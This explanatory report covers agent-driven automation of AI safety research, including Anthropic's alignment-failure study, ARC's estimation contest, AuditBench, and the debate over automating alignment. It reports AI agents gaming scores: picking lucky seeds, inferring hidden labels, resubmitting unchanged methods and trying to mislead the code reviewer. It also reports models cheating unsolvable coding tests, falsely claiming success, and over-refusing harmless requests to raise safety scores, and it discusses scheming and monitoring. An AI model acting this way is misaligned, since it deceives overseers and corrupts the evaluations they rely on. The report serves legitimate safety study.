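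Anthropic tried one of the methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, this method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and it had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but another method reached 0.97 and may never have been tried at this scale.

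Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too little information from the larger model because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two answers. A single failed trial doesn't rule this out, but the evidence for these methods so far comes from small models. Some of the agents' methods also depended on features of the datasets or models they had worked with, which might not recur in a production system.

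### Shortcuts the researchers hadn't foreseen

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem, and none of the researchers had predicted them. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so the student no longer needed the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others exploited the scoring by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest, or by inferring hidden labels from changes in the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

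Limiting the number of scores an agent could request helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten requests in hundreds of hours of work. When allowed more, the agents rationed their requests and used the same tricks. Testing on different data from the same subject didn't reliably expose the shortcuts either. In mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the training data also scored well on harder or newer problems, because those problems had the same patterns. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, where such patterns were harder to find, and kept mathematics and code for testing transfer.

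### Free-running agents or evolutionary search

Wen and colleagues considered evolutionary search but decided against it because selecting ideas by PGR takes into account only the result of a training run, not how the run went. If an idea scores badly because the updates to the model's weights grew out of control, evolutionary search may drop the idea and everything related to it. An agent that reads the training log can see what happened, lower the learning rate and try the idea again.

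Wen and colleagues also found that agents did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing than with no workflow. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents without a fixed workflow tended to test the assumption using little compute before starting a full training run. They saw these patterns repeatedly during development but did not validate them at full scale, and they give no figures for the comparison with evolutionary search.

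The objection applies mainly to searches that pass on only a score. GEPA and CodeEvolve also give the language model a record of what went wrong. Without assigned starting directions, the nine free agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly training the student on its own predictions. Islands and MAP-Elites are designed to prevent such convergence. The free agents ended with almost three times the human PGR but well short of 0.97. The researchers therefore had to supply the variety by hand.

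### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second project, published in August 2026, again let agents work freely but made the score much harder to exploit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small open-weight models to misbehave less. The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour with existing public benchmarks and matched each with a model that had plenty of room to improve.

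For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a model, which it then submitted to a separate evaluator. Because the agent did not submit a list of predictions and never saw the test questions, it could not infer individual labels from the score.

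The evaluator measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of the shares (the nth root of the product of n shares). A method that makes no progress on one benchmark therefore scores zero overall. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, compared with 36% for an ordinary average, which implies that it closed only about 8% of the gap on the third.

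The table gives the highest score for each failure among methods that passed a check on the model's general abilities.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | contradicts its own earlier answers when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
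| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it should express doubt | 39% |
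| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each failure has its own benchmarks and model, so the order doesn't show which failures are easiest to fix in general.

The check on general abilities could also miss large drops. The evaluator rejected a method only if the model's score on a test of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions fell by more than the measurement error. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Part of the safety gain may therefore have come from making the model less useful.

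### Withheld benchmarks, audits and larger models

For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents and did not tell them about it. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks. The researchers then chose whichever leading method did best on the withheld benchmark and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which also improved.

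The researchers had used the withheld benchmark to help choose the method, so a separate test is stronger evidence. They ran one with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and grades its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The new methods made the models safer on almost every kind of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

Using several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When a team of agents tried to improve results on only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and widened the gap by 12% on a third. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each improved results on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

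Even with several benchmarks, higher-scoring methods eventually stopped producing safer models. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking for deception and prompt injection. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, they scored 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The method from the middle of the ranking had already achieved nearly all of the measured safety gain. The study audited only four methods for each failure, so it can't rule out small further gains, but a team could reasonably stop such a search earlier and spend the money on more audits.

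### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. The contributors had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method scored higher than every human idea on all seven failures.

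The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. For deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents, averaged over the best methods from several runs, with 20% for the human researchers, averaged over six individual proposals. The gap is narrower between the best human idea, at 68%, and the best method from the main run, at 82%.

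The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. Their first proposals were therefore often no better than a good human one, and much of their advantage came from being able to try again. Repeated attempts are also cheap. Each agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, excluding GPUs. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

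Human ideas didn't help the agents either. In 30 runs that started from a human idea, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no higher. In the weak-to-strong project, by contrast, different starting directions helped a great deal. One possible reason for the difference is that published research on these failures already points to workable methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

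### Cheating attempts

After the runs, a monitoring model read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed those it flagged. The review confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved the code. Some transcripts belong to more than one group. Only one attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

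The 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor caught. Anthropic is fairly confident that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the evaluation itself.

They also argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against a benchmark rather than judged by fallible humans. They contrast it with the harder-to-check research discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, where Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automating such research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments.

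### From small models to an early Opus 4.8

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so the researchers also ran searches that scored ten safety problems together. Twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger open-weight models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, using scores from Petri. The agents improved both models on all ten problems, but the easiest way to score well was to make a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Without a check on refusals, the search would have picked a much less helpful model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest score was 48, from a version that refused too often, while the best version that passed every check scored 22.

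The last trial was closer to how a company might use such a system. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 datasets, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

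The winning dataset has about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the full report gives no figures for checking this claim. It compares the dataset only with those for two published open-weight models. One used about 300,000 pairs of answers, about 125 times as many examples, and the other used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, about 580 times as many.

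The comparison with the released model also favors the agent. The agent was trying to raise the same Petri score the researchers used to judge the result, while Anthropic's full training has to prepare a model for far more than these ten failures. A model also normally goes through a great deal of reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive it.

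## Which safety problems have a usable check and which do not

The agents in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's projects always had a numerical score to raise, but many AI safety problems have no such score. The evaluator checklist helps sort these problems, and its question about exactness matters most.

The table sorts ten problems by the best check now available. "Planted truth" means researchers created the thing to be found, so they know the right answer.

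| Safety problem | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem about a small program or a method of supervision | exact | Lean checks every step against the formal statement |
| Estimating a small network's average output from its weights | nearly exact | running the network on many inputs gives the answer, with a small sampling error |
| Finding a behaviour that researchers trained into a model | planted truth | the researchers know the behaviour, but a language model judges the guesses |
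| Recovering the mechanism of a network built to a known design | planted truth | the design is the answer key |
| Detecting requests for help with cyberattacks | proxy | test requests stand in for real attackers, who adapt |
| Making a model less deceptive or sycophantic | proxy | benchmark questions stand in for real use |
| Supervising a strong model with a weak one | proxy | two small models stand in for people and a superhuman AI |
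| Predicting how a capable model would behave in new situations | none | the situations that matter most are too dangerous to stage |
| Deciding whether a threat model (an account of how AI could cause harm) is right | none | the absence of harm so far doesn't refute it |
| Judging whether a concept is useful | none | the answer depends on years of later work |

### Proofs and their formal statements

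Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue over a claim, and a human judge picks the winner. The early theory assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power. A 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras described a more realistic protocol, and *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean that the protocol's main version is correct.

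Lean is the evaluator for this task, and checking a proof of this size takes little computing. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) calls the result "a fairly simple theorem", and AI systems now prove much harder ones. The main requirement is an expert's time to write and review the theorem statement.

As with the quantum programs, a proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Suppose a company wants its payment software never to send more than $1,000 without approval, and a programmer proves that no single transfer exceeds $1,000. Ten transfers of $900 would satisfy the theorem but send $9,000 without approval. A search for the fastest program that satisfies the theorem could easily find one that splits payments this way.

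Translation into Lean can go wrong in many smaller ways. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) describes a system that looks for mismatches between an informal claim and its Lean version and sorts them into 28 types. A proof also depends on its axioms and on any outside assumptions its writer adds. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes an automatic test that lists the axioms behind each of a project's 56 declarations. Readers can use such a list to see what to question, but Lean cannot check whether an assumption holds in the world.

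Debate depends heavily on its assumptions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to assume about a newer protocol. Human judgements must reward correct answers reliably enough, and debaters must not be able to win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. The protocol also assumes that small changes in the input probabilities don't change the result much. Whether real systems learn to debate as the theory predicts has to be tested separately. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play a debate game and report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

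### Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

The usual way to learn how a network behaves is to run it on many inputs, but this works badly for rare failures. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, a test on 100,000 inputs has a 90% chance of missing it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

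Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is trying to predict a network's behaviour from its weights without running it. ARC began with simple, untrained networks with random weights. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n-by-n table of weights, then replaces negative results with zero. The task is to find the average output over random inputs.

ARC's method calculates each layer's distribution of values from the previous layer's, without sampling. For example, if values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the negative ones are then set to zero, the average becomes 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Values in later layers are only approximately normal, so the method also tracks the most important deviations.

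For a given accuracy and depth, sampling time grows with n², while the time for ARC's method grows with n. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. With roughly the computing needed for N samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error under 30%, where sampling would probably have returned zero.

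This problem suits an automated search because sampling, though inefficient, provides a reference answer. In 2026 ARC turned it into a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such contests. Contestants submit a program that reads a network's weights and estimates the average of each output. The score, where lower is better, is

mean squared error × max(0.5, computing used / computing allowed).

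Sampling half as many inputs doubles the expected error but halves the second factor, so plain sampling scores the same at half the budget as at the full budget. To beat that score, a program has to get more accuracy from each operation.

The check takes little compute. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, which take about 4.2 million operations per input, so a contestant's budget covered about 65,000 inputs. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second could run a billion inputs in under a minute. A reference computed from those billion inputs would have a squared error about 15,000 times smaller than a contestant could expect from plain sampling within the budget.

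Yet a good score didn't always mean progress on ARC's problem. ARC wanted methods that read the weights, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best entries in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes one team that entered both kinds of program, though its details are less certain because it is a contestant's survey written with AI help. The team's sampling program scored 0.09 millionths, where lower is better, and its weight-based program scored 1.65 millionths. The weight-based program did worse than plain sampling, the method it was supposed to replace, which scored about 0.65 millionths.

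ARC's own method works less well on deep networks, and 32 layers is deep for it. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance. The score was nearly exact, but the contest still needed human judges, and the organisers also offered a separate prize for ideas. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC awards this prize at its own discretion and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and AI-optimised code that nobody can decipher.

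The contest also had problems with tampering. AIcrowd encouraged contestants to use language models, but warned that a program could cheat by altering the operation counter in memory. In the second phase it banned compiled code and any calculation the counter did not track. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry whose compute use varied across the 50 public networks but was identical on the private ones, which suggests that it treated the public networks specially. According to jamesrahenry's survey, two leading entries with smaller errors than any published technique could explain disappeared after a final rescoring.

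All this concerns random networks, and deviations that ARC's method can safely ignore there may matter a great deal in a trained network. One of ARC's researchers lists other missing pieces, none of which the contest measures, including a way to handle real inputs, such as users' messages, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward. He considers this definition the most neglected part of the programme.

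### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also create a check by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. One subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Together, these combinations produced 56 models.

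The benchmark's main use is to compare auditing tools. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model using one tool, writes 25,000 tokens as it investigates, and makes ten guesses about the model's planted behaviour. Another language model decides whether any guess matches. Scoring one tool takes 16 runs on each of 56 models, or 896 runs and about 22 million tokens. If the runs were independent, the success rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a search could distinguish a large improvement from chance but not a small one.

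With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a helper model write many fragments of plain text for the audited model to continue, which can reveal things the model hides in conversation. Tools that read or change the model's activations did less well, and one that pushed the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. With this tool, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

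The results behind these averages vary widely with how the flaw was planted. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the best tool reached 86.6%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than plain chat. A search scored only on the first kind of model would pick a tool that is nearly useless on the second. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble more. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually.

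A long search could also exploit the scoring, because the 14 behaviours are public and the agent has ten guesses. An agent that ignored the model and guessed ten of the 14 would succeed 71% of the time, well above the best real tool. Keeping some behaviours secret for the final test would fix this.

A tool may also fail when its makers have to build it from the flawed model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises experiments by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on small models fixated on Italian food or military submarines. Oracles made from a model with one fixation consistently underreported that fixation, though they could detect the other. If a company's only suitable starting model has an unknown flaw, its oracle may miss that flaw. A test that builds the oracle from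 a clean model won't reveal this problem.

Tests of interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, can use the same approach. A researcher can build a small network that sorts a list by a known procedure, then score an interpretability method by how much of the procedure it recovers. This test needs few resources and has a clear answer. However, a network designed by hand is likely to be tidier than one that learned the task, so a method may pass the test and still fail on a real model.

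### Benchmarks in place of behaviour

Reducing sycophancy is a typical task with only a proxy score. It meets most of the checklist, since each attempt in Anthropic's study took about half an hour on one GPU and the score rose gradually. But these qualities also make it easy for a search to keep raising the score after the behaviour has stopped improving, as Anthropic found in its audits for deception.

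Passing every question also doesn't rule out failures in use. A model that fails on 1% of cases still has a 5% chance of passing all 300 randomly chosen questions. In a service with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day, even if the questions matched real use perfectly. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

Proxy scores are still useful for comparing methods and discarding bad ones. A better sycophancy score shows that a model does better on the kind of questions in the test, but it is weaker evidence that the model will tell a user an unwelcome truth in a long conversation about the user's health.

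### Judgements without a score

At the end of this work, somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, call the result an overall safety assessment. In their version, it estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The only evaluator today is expert judgement, which takes weeks of skilled work. The full consequences of a mistake may become clear only after release.

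Researchers can't put a capable model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how informative each proxy is about what the capable model would do in that position. The evidence also overlaps, which makes it hard to combine.

Suppose the experts begin with a 20% probability that a model is scheming, and ten studies then find no scheming. Each study has a 30% chance of missing a scheming model and never flags an honest one. If the studies are independent, the probability that all ten would miss a scheming model is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The probability that this model is scheming therefore falls to about one in 700,000.

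But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study clear a scheming model. The probability is then

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%,

or about one in 41. No single study has to contain a mistake for the first answer to be wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. An agent rewarded for a convincing, reassuring report would have every incentive to produce the first calculation.

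Concepts are even harder to score. The researcher who outlines ARC's programme says that "mechanistic", one of its central terms, has no clear definition. The concept has helped ARC find better algorithms, which is some evidence that it is useful, but nobody could have computed that evidence when ARC was deciding whether to spend years on the concept.

### Whether progress on checkable problems will carry over

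After their weak-to-strong project, Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to "designing evals". If people can supply a metric that is hard to overfit, agents can do much of the remaining work. Wen and colleagues also think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no metric, because people could then train stronger systems on imperfect human judgements.

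The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a broader case for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), where he distinguishes research by how people evaluate it. They evaluate "number-go-up" work by checking whether a metric improved. They evaluate "normal science", which includes mathematics, by checking whether an experiment is sound, a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. To evaluate "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think about it.

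Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. He expects AI to be able to do much of this research safely, including testing ways to supervise AI and detect scheming, and studying how models behave on tasks that nobody can check. The results would then help people automate conceptual alignment research. He thinks this has a real chance of working but could fail for lack of time or money, or because the AI systems sabotage the research.

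Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go badly wrong even without sabotage. Their main concern is training agents on human approval. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, and reviewers can recognise only half of them. Training removes 45 of the 50 they can recognise and none of the others. Reviewers now find five errors instead of 50 and may think the work is ten times as reliable, but 55 errors remain, including the 50 they cannot recognise.

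Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the experiment to the model under test. Later experiments would usually expose a wrong result in physics, but in alignment an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

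Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is hard to evaluate, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do well-specified experiments. They disagree about whether we can tell that agents who do such experiments well will also do conceptual research well. Carlsmith thinks that careful study of models' behaviour can reveal a lot about how they will do on unchecked tasks, provided the models aren't deliberately distorting the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can measure whether good performance carried over to a task without some way to judge performance on that task.

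The experiments so far favour caution about this step. For example, the weak-to-strong method made no measurable difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests from spring 2026 on coding tasks that had no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Research questions often have no good answer within the time available, and an agent that can't admit this will produce a bad one. However, developers could catch and count the behaviour in both tests, so they can also train against it.

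Two of the researchers behind the warning, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, have since joined an effort to automate more of the theory. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues argue that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give people confidence in a superhuman system before they train it. A later version of their announcement, *Resolution fka Sequent*, claims that theory makes more automation possible because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". That is plausible for choosing between research directions, where a proof can settle a question that experiments would leave open. But a proof can support a decision to release a model only to the extent that its assumptions hold, and testing the assumptions behind debate would take many experiments.

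### Capability research and safety research

A tool that works best on checkable problems may speed up AI capability research more than safety research. Bowkis and colleagues think that work without clear criteria is more common in alignment than in capability research. A capability team can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust the training, but an alignment team can't directly measure what it wants to know. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that capability research can ultimately rely on objective measures such as revenue, and that its failures are usually recoverable.

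The arithmetic is the same as for speeding up a kernel that takes up part of a training run. Suppose that 80% of capability work and 40% of safety work is checkable, and that automation makes the checkable part ten times as fast without affecting the rest. These shares are invented, since neither Carlsmith nor Bowkis and colleagues estimate them.

| Kind of research | Checkable share | Speedup of that share | Time needed (originally 100) | Overall speedup |
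|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 10 times | 28 | 3.6 times |
| Safety | 40% | 10 times | 64 | 1.6 times |
| Safety, with faster automation | 40% | 20 times | 62 | 1.6 times |
| Safety, with better evaluators | 60% | 10 times | 46 | 2.2 times |

Under these assumptions, capability research gains more than twice as much, though the real difference could be smaller. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that much alignment work is probably ordinary engineering, such as debugging code and preparing data, which agents speed up regardless of the project's purpose. Capability research also has parts that can't be scored, such as choosing research directions. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because companies that want to automate valuable work will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. He also warns that the solutions could arrive too late to help alignment.

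The known uses of evolutionary search are mostly for improving capability. Google used it to speed up Gemini's training, its data centres and its chips, while the one clear safety use is the improved misuse detector. Faster kernels also reduce the computing time that safety experiments need, but a company that uses most of its computing to build more capable models will put most of the saved time there too. How much safety research benefits therefore depends partly on how companies allocate their computing, which they can change more quickly than they can invent a new evaluator.

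### What better evaluators would change

In the table, doubling the speed of automation barely helps safety research, while raising the checkable share from 40% to 60% helps a good deal. A small example of raising the checkable share is ARC's 2025 decision to reorganise its work around a concrete goal, beating random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the fastest year of progress its author had seen there since 2022, and credits most of that progress to this goal. ARC says it found the details that made its method accurate only because it had adopted the goal. The question of whether a model is secretly dangerous remained, but researchers could now tell success from failure on part of it.

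Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests for research judgement. One is to give agents the notes and code from a finished research project too recent to be in their training data, and see whether they reach conclusions that later work supported. Another is to measure how much an AI assistant or a method such as debate improves a non-expert's answers to questions that an expert can judge but the non-expert can't.

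They also suggest a planted-truth test for research itself. One team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The score could combine the share of errors found with the number of false alarms, so that a team can't win by flagging everything. If one team planted 40 errors and the other found 30, the organisers would know which ten the other team missed and could study why.

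A high score would show that reviewers can find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Organisers could make the test harder by adding real mistakes from older papers that reviewers missed and later work exposed. These are closer to the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, but they exclude mistakes that nobody has found yet.
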